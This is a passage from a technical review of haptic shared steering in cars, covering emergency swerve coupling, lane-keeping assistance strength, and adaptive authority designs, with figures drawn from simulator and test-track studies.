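The thresholds favour strong coupling or decoupling less than they seem to. A system that is wrong in a quarter of its swerves sounds easy to improve on, but a justified swerve is possible only in an emergency, while a false one can happen at any time. If a driver needs an emergency swerve once in ten years and drives 12,000 km a year, one wrong swerve for every 2.8 justified ones means one wrong swerve in 28 years, or about 330,000 km. The system would have to do better than that for strong coupling to be safer, if every wrong swerve led into oncoming traffic.

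Drivers' expectations also matter. The Michigan drivers knew that the system would steer and had felt it do so ten times by the last drive. People who don't expect a swerve tend to resist it. The drivers in Heesen and colleagues' test-track experiment did not expect one, and coupling did not help them at all. If leaving the lane in a false swerve counts as a collision, decoupling was safer in that experiment as long as fewer than 48% of swerves were wrong.

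If the Michigan figures are taken literally, strong coupling is never the best choice. Decoupling leads to the fewest collisions when up to about 27% of the system's swerves are wrong, and weak coupling does above that. The differences near that threshold are far too small to rely on, but a fixed, strong setting has no obvious advantage except that it works without steer-by-wire. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a system that couples strongly only when it is confident about the obstacle.

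### Is the help better than no help?

An older simulator study at Delft also measured how drivers performed without help. In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*, Mulder and Abbink (2011) tested shared steering when drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle.

| Steering | Obstacles hit |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 21.2% |
| Shared, system works | 15.2% |
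| Shared, system fails | 64.7% |
| Full automation, system fails | 100% |

The drivers avoided about a third of the crashes that a fully automated car would have had, which Mulder and Abbink could fairly count as a benefit of sharing control. But when the system failed, the drivers hit three times as many obstacles as they did without it, either because they had to overcome its torque or because they were relying on it.

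Shared steering prevents 6 collisions per 100 emergencies when the system works and adds 43.5 when it fails, so it is safer than driving alone only if the system fails in fewer than about 12% of emergencies. If full automation never hit anything when it worked, it would lead to fewer collisions than the driver alone as long as it failed in fewer than 21% of emergencies.

By this calculation, shared steering is never the safest option. If the system fails in fewer than 21% of emergencies, full automation is safer, and above that the driver is safer alone. This result depends on the working system having helped by only six percentage points. Stronger help might prevent more collisions, as it did in the motorcycle study, but it would also be harder to override when the system failed.

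### Four seconds instead of one

Drivers correct a system's mistakes better when they have more time. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) had 11 people drive a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along a road with obstacles on its centre line. The obstacles became visible 40 m ahead, which gave the driver about four seconds to respond. Each run had ten obstacles. The driver could not see two of them and the system could not detect another two, so each could prevent collisions that the other would have caused.

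The experiment compared three ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the system. In the first, the system steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the second, the driver steered until the system predicted a collision and took over. In the third, they turned the wheel together, and drivers gained or gave up control by tightening or relaxing their grip.

Combining the driver and the system reduced collisions with obstacles that only one of them could detect, compared with either steering alone. It also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both could detect, because each could disturb the other. The button worked worst when the system missed an obstacle, and the automatic takeover worked worst when the driver couldn't see one. Steering together gave the best results overall.

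That result favours shared control more than the Delft figures do, and the extra time is a likely reason. The participants also knew that the system would miss some obstacles, so they had more reason to keep watching than drivers who have been told that the system always helps, like those in the later Michigan experiment.

### How drivers judge a system that makes mistakes

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked 24 drivers to rate two ways of dividing the steering between driver and system, both of which failed in every drive. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep control of automated systems and responsibility for what those systems do.

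The drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way country road. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles while five others came towards them. The system followed a recorded path that at one point crossed that of a motorcycle, as if the system had failed to detect the motorcycle. The system gave no warning, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system might make such mistakes.

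Each person drove four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In traded control, the system gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque, about 1 N at the rim. It began to take the steering back once the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

Traded control was therefore extremely easy to override, but drivers corrected the failures later and used more torque than with shared control. Their time to collision with the motorcycle was also shorter (p = 0.03). Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, applied a stricter significance threshold to the same experiment because it involved several tests. By that standard, the differences in reaction time and torque are significant, but the difference in time to collision is not.

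After every drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Suryana reports the gaps below, which remain after the statistical model accounts for how each person drove.

| Statement | Points higher with shared control | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| I felt safe | 1.17 | yes |
| I had sufficient control | 1.03 | yes |
| I understood the car's behaviour | 0.85 | yes |
| We were working together | 0.79 | yes |
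| I trusted the car | 0.68 | yes |
| The car understood my intentions | 0.38 | no |
| I felt responsible | 0.28 | no |

George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because they had not predicted them and did not correct for testing seven statements. They also deliberately kept both designs simple. A traded system that announced when it was taking the steering back might have scored better, since several drivers complained about readjusting after abrupt changes of control.

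Torque conflict did not differ significantly between the two designs, but the more conflict there was in a drive, the less drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions (p = 0.001). Their ratings apparently fell by about a third of a point for each standard deviation of conflict. In their comments, drivers said they felt understood when the wheel offered little resistance and misunderstood when it pushed hard against what they were trying to do.

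The car followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver did, so it did not adapt to anyone's intentions. A designer can therefore make drivers feel understood by reducing the opposing torque, without making the system any better at choosing where to steer. Conversely, drivers may feel misunderstood by a system that applies strong torque to steer them away from a real obstacle.

Drivers' ratings of control were an even poorer guide to their actual control, since those who reacted later to a failure gave higher ratings (p = 0.014). George and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that drivers may notice a late correction more because it has to be larger. High ratings for control therefore don't show that drivers can correct a system in time.

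The amount of authority also affects whom drivers blame. *Impact of control authority on the drivers' perceived responsibility*, another Delft study, varied the strength of shared steering and examined how people judged the system's mistakes. When the car had more authority, drivers felt less responsible for the outcome and held the automation more responsible, up to a point. One of George and colleagues' participants also felt less responsible when the wheel forced a manoeuvre on them. The law generally holds the driver of a partially automated car responsible, but seven of the eight Michigan drivers whose strongly coupled car steered into oncoming traffic failed to prevent the collision.

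## Comfort and acceptability in everyday lane keeping

Lane-keeping assistance can act on the wheel during every drive, unlike assistance with an emergency swerve. Most ratings of steering assistance at different strengths come from lane keeping, where no collision is imminent and the driver has time to notice how the wheel feels.

### Weak help goes a long way

Mars, Deroo and Hoc (2014), in *Analysis of Human-Machine Cooperation When Driving*, compared driving without steering assistance to driving with five strengths of continuous assistance. Drivers and system worked together best when the system had fairly low authority. More authority improved neither the steering nor the drivers' impressions of it, although poor visibility might justify more.

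According to Huijsing's review of this experiment, drivers put less effort into steering and made fewer corrections with low to medium assistance. At the strongest setting, their effort rose significantly because they were competing with the system for control of the wheel, and the car wandered more in its lane. Drivers' ratings of comfort, safety, control and attention improved with weak assistance, but less so with the strongest.

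Park and colleagues also varied how far the car could drift from the lane centre before the system began to pull. Their model put the preferred torque at 2.32 N·m and the best starting point at 0.27 m from the centre.

*A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018), apparently an earlier account of the same experiment, describes what went wrong on either side of that optimum. With 1 N·m, the car wandered too much. With 2 N·m, drivers reported the most positive emotions and high satisfaction. When the system intervened only once the car was 0.8 m off centre, most drivers felt it acted too late and didn't work properly. Many of them noticed the drift late, or felt the correction and then jerked the wheel.

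The optimum of 2.32 N·m and a 0.27 m starting point is approximate, because a model interpolated it from the settings drivers tried, and nobody drove with those exact values. Drivers' experience also didn't differ between a system that started at 0.4 m and one that was always active. The earlier account recommends the always-active version because it kept the car steadiest.

Simulators may also be a poor place to measure this preference. Wei (2025) asked professional drivers to rate two steering aids in an advanced simulator and in a real car. Ratings from the two settings agreed on most points, including safety and how well the aids worked, but differed significantly on how intensely the lane departure prevention system intervened. Marcano and colleagues found that few shared-control experiments used real vehicles, so most of the evidence on how strong the help should be comes from simulators.

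### Guiding all the time or only near the edge

Drivers don't usually try to stay exactly in the middle of the lane. They let the car drift and correct it when it gets too close to the edge. A system could likewise leave the wheel alone until the car gets that close.

A simulator experiment at Delft in 2015 compared this approach with continuous guidance. Thirty-two people drove with each of five versions of the steering for about seven minutes, at a fixed 100 km/h on a winding, empty road with a single 3.6 m lane. One version gave no help. Two guided the car continuously towards the lane centre, one with twice the other's torque for the same error. The last two acted only when the car was heading for a position more than 0.5 m from the centre. The simpler one stopped as soon as the car was back inside that band, while the other continued until the car was almost central.

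The experimenters had warned the drivers that the system might shut down, and it did so near the end of each drive, about 1.5 seconds before a curve. The last two columns of the table compare that curve with an identical one earlier in the drive.

| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre (cm) | Usefulness (−2 to +2) | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | Largest error in the earlier curve (cm) | Largest error after shutdown (cm) |
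|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 44 | 46 |
| Outside the band only | 21 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 42 | 46 |
| Outside the band, then back to the centre | 19 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 37 | 48 |
| Continuous | 16 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 34 | 56 |
| Continuous, double torque | 14 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 27 | 68 |

Lane keeping became more accurate as guidance increased, but all four systems were about equally good at preventing large errors over the whole drive. The largest error averaged 77 cm without help and between 55 and 60 cm with each system. Continuous guidance therefore adds little if the designer only wants to keep the car out of the next lane.

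Drivers still preferred continuous guidance at normal strength to the simpler band system, and this was the only significant difference in satisfaction. Some volunteered that the simpler band system's sudden switching was annoying and hard to interpret. Drivers rated every system as more useful than driving unaided, but none as significantly more pleasant.

Doubling the guidance torque cut satisfaction by about half, though with this sample the drop could be due to chance. Some drivers resisted the strong guidance and others nearly let go of the wheel, so the torque they applied varied about 2.6 times as much from person to person as it did with normal guidance. Some said the strong version left them too little to do, and the measurements support this. With nobody touching the wheel, the strong system would have kept the car 16 cm from the centre on average, and the driver reduced that only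 to 14 cm. At normal strength, the driver reduced the average from 29 cm to 16 cm.

The strong version also caused the worst aftereffect when it shut down. It reduced the largest error in the earlier curve by 18 cm compared with unaided driving, but after the shutdown drivers strayed 22 cm further than those who had driven without help. A car 1.8 m wide has 90 cm to spare on each side of a 3.6 m lane, so the average driver stayed in lane. The aftereffect was also brief. Neither band system caused a detectable aftereffect, because drivers had been steering by themselves nearly all the time.

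The experimenters considered these aftereffects less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. They compared the minimum time left before the car would have left its lane, which averaged 3.7 seconds after the strong system shut down and 2.4 seconds for unaided drivers during the main part of the drive. But the first figure covers about 14 seconds of driving and the second more than six minutes, and a longer drive has more chances to produce a low minimum. Over the same 14 seconds of road, the minimum for unaided drivers averaged 5.2 seconds, so losing the strong guidance left drivers worse off than never having had it.

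### The same designs in a truck

Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Haptic lane-keeping assistance for truck driving*, adapted these designs for a real truck. Fifteen licensed truck drivers, all Volvo employees, drove on a test track at 85 km/h, once while watching the road and once while searching for shapes on a tablet. The truck was 2.5 m wide and the lane 3.6 m, leaving 55 cm on each side. The researchers expected drivers to like continuous guidance least, because professional drivers have settled habits about where to place the truck.

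The simple band system applied a constant 1.5 N·m whenever the truck was heading more than 0.4 m off centre. The other band system and the continuous one applied more torque for larger errors.

| Guidance | Usefulness (−2 to +2) | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | Drivers who ranked it first | Drivers who disliked its lane position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the band only | 0.33 | −0.13 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
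| Outside the band, then back to the centre | 0.41 | 0.30 | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Continuous | 0.41 | 0.45 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The drivers liked continuous guidance best, as in the simulator. The simple band system scored significantly worse than the other two for satisfaction, and ten of the fifteen drivers made negative comments about it. Roozendaal and colleagues suggest that the abrupt onset of its torque may have felt like a false alarm.

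The three systems had similar effects on safety. Distracted drivers left the lane about once per stretch of road without help and about a third as often with any of the systems. When drivers were watching the road, no system significantly reduced lane departures.

Nearly half of the drivers nevertheless disliked the lane position that the continuous system steered towards. Truck drivers steering on their own keep slightly to one side, and in this experiment they drove on average about 20 cm to the right of the centre. From the published formula, the continuous system would push back with a light but constant torque of about 0.7 N·m as long as the truck stayed there. Roozendaal and colleagues suspect that over a long working day this mismatch would make drivers dissatisfied and perhaps lead them to switch the system off, but each of their drivers drove only three laps, less than 20 km, with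 each system.

### Why drivers liked full support

Mars, Deroo and Hoc's results suggest that designers should keep the system's authority fairly low. By contrast, *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) found that acceptance kept rising as the system did more. That study varied steering support in curves and left the wheel at its ordinary stiffness.

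In the experiment described in Huijsing's thesis, eighteen people drove through twelve curves with a 205 m radius at a fixed 80 km/h, with support set at 0, 25, 50, 75, 92 or 100% of what the curve needed. In the five assisted drives, the system also corrected departures from its path, always with the same strength. This path cut the corners moderately and closely matched the average path drivers took without help.

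Satisfaction kept rising up to full support, while usefulness levelled off at about 75%. The median rating of the controller's quality, on a ten-point scale, rose from 6.5 at 25% support to 9 at full support. Some drivers preferred 75%, and some found the task slightly boring at the highest levels. No one rated driving without support, so the experiment can't show that people prefer full support to steering alone.

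Full support also reduced steering effort, measured from squared torque as in Iwano and colleagues' experiment, by 81% compared with unaided driving, which corresponds to about 56% less torque. At 25% support, however, drivers put in more effort than with no support. The system supplied very little of the torque for the curve but still corrected their path, and in the middle of the curves they were mostly pushing against its corrections.

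Torque conflict was 70% lower at full support than at 25%, but the counting method probably exaggerates this drop. A driver's push against the system counted as conflict only if it exceeded a tenth of the system's largest torque in that drive. That torque grows with support, so the same small push could count at 25% but not at 100%. Huijsing notes that this made conflict on straight roads easier to register at low support.

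Conflict accounts for only about 12% of the variation in drivers' usefulness ratings (correlation −0.34) and 18% in their satisfaction ratings (−0.42).

"Full" support also applied little torque. Huijsing measured the stiffness of the simulator's wheel at 0.49 N·m/rad. Holding the wheel at 20 degrees against this stiffness alone would take less than 0.2 N·m, or about 1 N at the rim of a wheel with a 0.19 m radius. The 2.32 N·m that Park and colleagues' drivers preferred is more than ten times as much. A system can therefore do nearly all the steering in a gentle curve with less torque than a lane-keeping system uses to correct a drifting car.

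### Is it the path or the resistance?

These results may differ because drivers like strong help along a path they would have chosen anyway, but dislike a wheel that resists them when they want to steer differently. At the strongest setting in Mars, Deroo and Hoc's experiment, drivers steered against the system. Huijsing's drivers had little reason to, because full support turned the wheel roughly to where they wanted it. Huijsing also reports that drivers in Ghys's earlier experiment accepted 92% support better than 50%.

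The evidence is most direct for drivers' dislike of resistance. Park, Han and Kwahk (2021), in *Toward Trustworthy and Comfortable Lane Keeping Assistance System*, tested twelve versions of a system that reduced its torque when the driver pushed, and found that a suitable reduction improved the driving experience. Park (2018) identified three measurements that differ when lane-keeping help feels intrusive: the car's sideways speed, quick movements of the steering wheel, and the torque with which the system interrupts the driver. Stiffness is less well studied. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, found more conflict with a fixed, high stiffness than with a varying one, but Huijsing thinks the exact effect of stiffness on drivers still needs a separate experiment.

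The evidence that drivers care about the path is mixed. The truck drivers did complain about their system's lane position. Scholtens and colleagues argue that conflict gives drivers a reason to reject shared steering, but their controller, which followed a more natural path, reduced conflict by more than half without significantly improving ratings. According to Huijsing, fitting the path to each driver didn't significantly raise ratings in earlier experiments either. An average path with moderate corner cutting may already be close enough for most people, or groups of sixteen or eighteen drivers may be too small to show the difference.

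Another, simpler explanation is that people like whatever saves them work. In Huijsing's experiment, more support meant less effort at every step above 25%, and ratings rose as well. In Mars, Deroo and Hoc's experiment, effort fell and then rose again at the strongest setting, where ratings also improved less. These results fit both explanations. Testing full support along a path that drivers dislike would distinguish between them, because the system would save work in the curve while steering the car where drivers don't want it. Huijsing tried such mismatches only in the computer simulation, so no drivers rated them.

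The 2015 Delft experiment gives some reason to doubt that reducing drivers' workload is enough to satisfy them. Drivers rated their workload lowest with the strong guidance, at 24 out of 100 compared with 28 for the normal version, but they weren't more satisfied with it. Neither the workload nor the satisfaction difference between the two versions was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

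### Driving faster and getting used to it

The speed was fixed in that experiment, as in Huijsing's and the truck experiment. That makes the versions easy to compare, but it prevents drivers from using the extra safety to drive faster.

Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2016) let them do so in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* In a simulator, 24 people drove a 1.8 m wide car along 13.9 km of curved road, in a 2.2 m wide lane between rows of cones, which left 20 cm on each side of the car. They were asked to drive as they normally would and hit as few cones as possible.

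Drivers went 7 km/h faster on average with continuous guidance than without it. They stayed in the lane better and reported a lower workload, but the higher speed offsets part of the benefit by lengthening the stopping distance. A hard stop at 8 m/s² takes 48 m from 100 km/h and 55 m from 107 km/h.

Two changes to the design prevented the speeding. One system guided the car only when it was heading outside a band around the lane centre. The other guided it continuously but faded the guidance out between 125 and 130 km/h, so drivers who went faster had to steer alone. Both still improved lane keeping compared with unaided driving. The fading system also kept workload lower, but the band system did not reduce it significantly.

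Drivers in the 2015 experiment preferred continuous guidance to the simple band, but a band leaves no aftereffect when it fails and doesn't encourage speeding. Fading the guidance out at high speed may let designers keep the more popular design, although Melman and colleagues' abstract doesn't report how much drivers liked each version.

In *Driver adaptation to haptic shared control of the steering wheel* (2014), Mars, Deroo and Charron followed two groups of drivers in a simulator over an extended period, one with shared steering and one without. Both groups then drove a final trial with shared steering, during which the system failed.

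The two groups' driving developed similarly, which suggests that people adjust quickly to the feel of a guided wheel and then change little. But drivers who had practised with the system found it harder to compensate when it failed. Mars and colleagues think that repetition had strengthened the drivers' internal sense of how the guided wheel behaves. The drivers also didn't seem to make the task harder for themselves when the system made it easier, which seems to conflict with the speeding in Melman and colleagues' experiment. A 2.2 m lane may be a special case, because it makes the benefit of the guidance obvious and gives drivers an immediate reason to go faster.

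### From a drifting car to an obstacle

Designers can't use ratings from lane keeping to predict how drivers will judge an emergency swerve. In these experiments, the driver and the system might disagree about 20 cm of lane position or when to turn into a bend, but in a swerve, a driver who hasn't seen the obstacle disagrees with the system about whether to turn at all.

The torques also differ widely. The truck's simple band system used 1.5 N·m, an eighth of the strongest assistance in the motorcycle study. A system that holds the car 14 cm from the lane centre may still be unable to swerve, so lane-keeping accuracy cannot replace a test with obstacles.

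These experiments also don't show whether daily lane-keeping help would prepare drivers for a swerve. Drivers who are used to a wheel that moves under their hands might resist it less, and Fricke and colleagues' drivers could loosen their grip when told to. But drivers might also leave more of the steering to the system and react late when it fails, as the aftereffects suggest. A test would need drivers who had used the help for weeks and didn't know an obstacle was coming.

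## Changing the authority from moment to moment

Drivers tend to like light help while they keep their lane, but a distracted driver needs a strong pull on the wheel to steer around an obstacle. No fixed setting suits both, so some researchers vary the system's authority during the drive. They have tried basing the changes on the time left before the car leaves its lane, how firmly drivers grip the wheel, the force they apply to turn it, and the room left to avoid a collision.

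### Stiffer near the edge of the lane

In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) stiffened the wheel as the car came closer to leaving its lane. They measured closeness as the time left before the car would cross the line, which is one second for a car half a metre away and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s. An earlier controller that used the distance from the lane centre instead had increased conflict between driver and system.

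The simplest calculation assumes that the car will hold its present course. Zwaan and colleagues allowed for a narrow cone of possible courses, which gave them separate times for the left and right edges. When the shorter time is above two seconds, the wheel keeps its ordinary stiffness, 0.49 N·m/rad in their simulator. They chose two seconds because drivers on a straight road correct their course, on average, about 1.3 seconds before they would cross the line. Below two seconds, the stiffness K rises along part of a cosine curve:

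K = 0.49 + 0.97 × [1 + cos((t + 2) × π/4)]

Here t is the time to the lane edge in seconds. At t = 2 the cosine is −1, so the bracket is zero and the wheel feels normal. At t = 1 the cosine is −0.71, the bracket is 0.29, and K is 0.77. At t = 0 the cosine is zero and K reaches 1.46, three times its normal value. K rises no further if the car crosses the line, because the driver may have a good reason to leave the lane.

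| Time to lane edge (s) | Stiffness (N·m/rad) | Spring torque at a 20° gap (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| 0, or outside the lane | 1.46 | 0.51 |

The curve starts gently because drivers in the 2015 Delft experiment had disliked guidance that switched on suddenly. Zwaan and colleagues also built a one-sided version, in which the stiffness depends on which edge the driver is steering towards. Near the right-hand edge, the wheel is stiff if the driver steers further right but has its normal stiffness if they steer back.

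Fourteen people drove a simulator at a fixed 86 km/h on a road that alternated between lanes 3.6 m and 2.2 m wide. They drove with each of the two adaptive versions, with the stiffness fixed at its lowest value, with it fixed at its highest, and without help. Zwaan and colleagues' 2018 thesis describes the experiment in full. On straight stretches, the fixed stiff wheel produced stronger conflicts than the other three systems. In wide curves, drivers spent 30% of the time pushing against the stiff wheel, compared with 11% for the others.

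Zwaan and colleagues conclude that adaptive stiffness keeps the safety benefit of a stiff wheel with less conflict, but the fixed soft wheel did this too. They judged safety by the tenth of each drive when the time to the lane edge was shortest. By this measure, all four systems were safer than unaided driving. The only significant difference among them was in narrow curves, where the two-sided adaptive system was safer than the soft wheel.

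The adaptive versions reduced the work of steering. Drivers applied less torque than with the stiff wheel, and in narrow lanes they reversed the wheel less often than with the soft one. They don't seem to have noticed, since their ratings of workload, usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the four systems. The average ratings may hide a disagreement between drivers. Judging by their comments, some disliked the system's path and rated the system worse as the wheel became stiffer, while others were comfortable with the path and rated the system better.

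The differences were small partly because the adaptive wheel's stiffness changed little. It averaged 0.50 N·m/rad in the wide lane, practically the ordinary value, and about 0.7 in the narrow one, roughly a fifth of the way to the maximum. The cars' rotation also varied about three and a half times as much as the cone of courses assumed, so the wheel stiffened later and less than it should have. Zwaan and colleagues had set the maximum where pilot drivers began to complain about a constant stiffness. They suggest that drivers might accept a higher maximum if they felt it only near the edge.

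A higher maximum stiffness would make abrupt changes in the system's torque larger. These changes sometimes occurred in the narrow lane because the time to the lane edge fluctuates sharply. In this simulator, going from the lowest stiffness to the highest would add only 0.34 N·m at a 20-degree gap. If the stiffness ranged from 6 to 18 N·m/rad, the same change would add 4.2 N·m, which a driver would feel as a jolt.

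The rule also stiffens the wheel against a driver who crosses the line on purpose to avoid something. It adds no stiffness when the car is in the middle of its lane and heading straight for a motorcycle. An emergency system would also have to use the time to collision.

### Reading the driver's grip

A system can also take its cue from the driver. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, drivers wore an armband that measured the electrical activity of their forearm muscles, which rises as the grip tightens. Each driver first squeezed the wheel as hard as possible to set a personal maximum. The experiment then compared two opposite rules for the weight that multiplies the system's torque:

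- help falls with grip: weight = 1 − grip / maximum grip
- help rises with grip: weight = grip / maximum grip

When a driver grips the wheel at 20% of maximum, the system's weight is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. The first rule treats a tighter grip as a sign that the driver wants more control.

Ten young men each made a double lane change between cones at 50 km/h, five times with each rule, five times with each of two fixed strengths and five times without help. Their grip averaged about 8% of maximum, so the first rule gave an average weight of about 0.92, close to the strong fixed setting of 1. The second gave an average of about 0.08, close to no help, although the weight was probably higher while they were steering hard.

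The results fit this. After the first lane change, cars were on average 28 cm from the lane centre with the falling rule and 34 cm with strong fixed help, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.86). They were 41 cm away with the rising rule and 44 cm without help. Drivers' ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between versions, and the experimenters didn't ask drivers which version they preferred.

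The follow-up, *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2021), kept the falling rule and tested 18 people, both attentive and distracted. When distracted, drivers heard a number every three seconds and added it to the one before. They could still watch the road, unlike the distracted drivers in the motorcycle study. Each driver compared the three kinds of steering in pairs, so each kind could win at most two comparisons from each driver.

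| Driver | Help | Driver's torque (N·m) | Distance from lane centre after first change (cm) | Comparisons won, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | None | 1.03 | 43 | 0.65 |
| Attentive | Fixed | 0.73 | 35 | 0.88 |
| Attentive | Falls with grip | 0.63 | 37 | 1.47 |
| Distracted | None | 1.03 | 43 | 0.35 |
| Distracted | Fixed | 0.72 | 36 | 1.06 |
| Distracted | Falls with grip | 0.64 | 32 | 1.59 |

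Drivers clearly preferred the grip-based help, but the experiment doesn't show that they liked it because it adapted. Their grip averaged about 7% of maximum, which gave the help a weight of about 0.93, on a scale where 1 is the setting for a fully automated lane change. The fixed help had a weight of 0.25, so drivers were mostly choosing between strong and weak help. Testing a fixed system with a weight of 0.93 would have shown whether they preferred the adaptation or just the stronger help. The cones also marked the path, which left drivers little room to disagree with a strong system about where to go.

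Using grip as the signal could backfire in an emergency, because startled drivers clench the wheel. If a driver's grip jumps to 60% of maximum just as the system begins to swerve, a rule that lowers the system's weight as grip rises would cut the weight to 0.4. This would reduce a pull of 6 N·m to 2.4 N·m, while the clenched arms would also resist more. A rule that raises the weight with grip would strengthen the pull, but it would also strengthen it against a driver who was gripping hard to stop a false swerve. Neither rule can distinguish the two cases, because grip force doesn't indicate which way the driver wants to steer.

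### Giving way to a push

In Park and colleagues' study of twelve lane-keeping designs, the system weakened its own torque according to the driver's torque on the wheel, which does have a direction. The idea came from a preliminary study, where satisfaction dropped because drivers felt the help was interfering. Park and colleagues fitted a regression model to predict satisfaction from the design's settings, then used it to calculate the best settings. This is one of the few adaptive designs that researchers tuned directly to drivers' opinions.

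A simple version of such a rule shows what yielding does. Let S be the system's torque when nobody opposes it, D the driver's opposing torque, and r the amount by which the system gives way:

system torque = S − r × D

If the system reduces its torque S by r N·m for each N·m the driver applies, the driver's torque D balances the system's at D = S / (1 + r). With S = 6 N·m, this takes 6 N·m if the system doesn't yield, 4 N·m if r = 0.5, and 3 N·m if r = 1. Yielding at r = 1 therefore halves the torque the driver needs to override the system, which a designer wants if the system may be wrong.

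The same rule can also stop a correct swerve. If a startled driver resists a 6 N·m pull with 3 N·m, a system that doesn't yield still has 3 N·m to turn the wheel. With r = 1, its torque drops to 3 N·m and the wheel doesn't move. Yielding too readily may let the car drift a few centimetres during lane keeping, but during a swerve it could lead to the collision the swerve was meant to avoid.

Other designs change where the system steers as well as how hard. *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* uses the driver's torque in planning the path, so the path moves towards the side the driver is pushing to. The driver can then move to a different position in the lane with less effort, and the system helps to hold it. *Automation-driver cooperative driving in presence of undetected obstacles* describes a system that the driver can briefly overrule, without switching it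 off, to avoid an obstacle it has missed.

Both designs treat every push on the wheel as intentional. Under the first design, a driver who holds the wheel straight by reflex would pull the system's path back towards the obstacle. A system could ignore pushes that last less than, say, half a second, but then it would also be slow to respond to a driver correcting its mistake.

### Handing over around an obstacle

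Authority also has to change when a car that has been steering itself meets an obstacle and the driver takes over. Pano and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars*, compared four ways of doing this in a simulator, on straight roads and in curves:

1. The system gradually moved from automatic steering to shared steering, and back again once the car had passed the obstacle.
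2. The system gradually gave up the steering altogether.
3. The system gave up the steering all at once.
4. The system kept steering, and the driver had to overpower it.

People steered better with the two gradual handovers than with the other two, and rated the experience higher. The driver's and system's torques also changed with the planned level of sharing, so the drivers felt the change as the designers intended.

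During a gradual handover lasting two seconds, a car at 90 km/h travels 50 m. If an obstacle is closer than that, the system is still pulling towards its old path while the driver steers around the obstacle, so the car may pass closer to it than the driver intends.

Once the driver is steering, a system can help by making the wheel lighter. Della Penna and colleagues reported in 2010 that reducing the stiffness of the wheel helps drivers in evasive manoeuvres. On a wheel that pulls back towards the centre with 4 N·m/rad, holding a 60-degree turn takes about 4.2 N·m, and halving the stiffness halves that torque. The system in this design doesn't push the wheel in either direction, so it can't create a torque conflict. But it doesn't help a driver who hasn't seen the obstacle, and a driver used to the heavier wheel may turn it too far.

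### Fuzzy rules and games

Many recent designs combine several signals. A common method is fuzzy logic, in which a situation can belong partly to more than one category. Suppose a system rates the danger as 60% "high" and 40% "low". One rule gives the system a weight of 0.8 when the danger is high, and another gives it 0.2 when the danger is low. The system's weight is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. As the danger grows, the weight rises smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold.

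Wang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Human–Machine Shared Steering Control Under High-Speed Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Scenarios*, set the weight from the driver's steering and the car's distance from the planned path to limit the harm from a driver's mistaken steering. They tested the design only in simulation, where it followed the path well and resolved the conflict between driver and system. A simulated driver has only the reflexes its designers give it, so conflicts with real drivers may be harder to resolve.

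Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A human–machine shared dual fuzzy authority allocation control strategy*, tested their design with people steering. To determine when a push on the wheel means that the driver wants to take over, they recorded drivers' torques on a steer-by-wire test bench, grouped the recordings by computer, and derived a torque threshold. The system used one set of fuzzy rules for emergencies and another for small corrections.

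Compared with a fixed weight, changing the authority from moment to moment cut the time taken to avoid an obstacle by 35% when driver and system disagreed. When they agreed, it cut the car's sideways error by 54% and its heading error by 11%. These results measure performance, not what drivers thought of the system. The threshold for taking over is a likely weak point. Drivers who rest a heavy hand on the wheel may cross it by accident, and drivers with a light touch may not reach it when they want to take over.

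Game theory can also be used to divide the steering, by treating the driver and system as two players with different goals. *Adaptive Allocation of Steering Control Weights for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) uses a Stackelberg game, in which the driver, as leader, chooses first and knows how the system, as follower, will respond.

For example, suppose the driver wants a steering angle of 5 degrees, the system wants 20, and the actual angle is the sum of their contributions. Each tries to minimise the square of the gap between the actual angle and its own target, plus the square of its own contribution. If the driver contributes d, the system's best response is (20 − d) / 2. A driver who anticipates this response does best to contribute −2 degrees. The system then contributes 11, and the angle is 9 degrees.

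If neither player could anticipate the other, the driver would contribute −3.3 degrees and the angle would be 8.3 degrees. Leading therefore saves the driver effort but leaves the angle slightly further from the one they wanted. The 2026 design adds fuzzy rules to the game that give the system more authority when the risk is high, and leave more to the driver when the risk is low and the driver and system strongly disagree.

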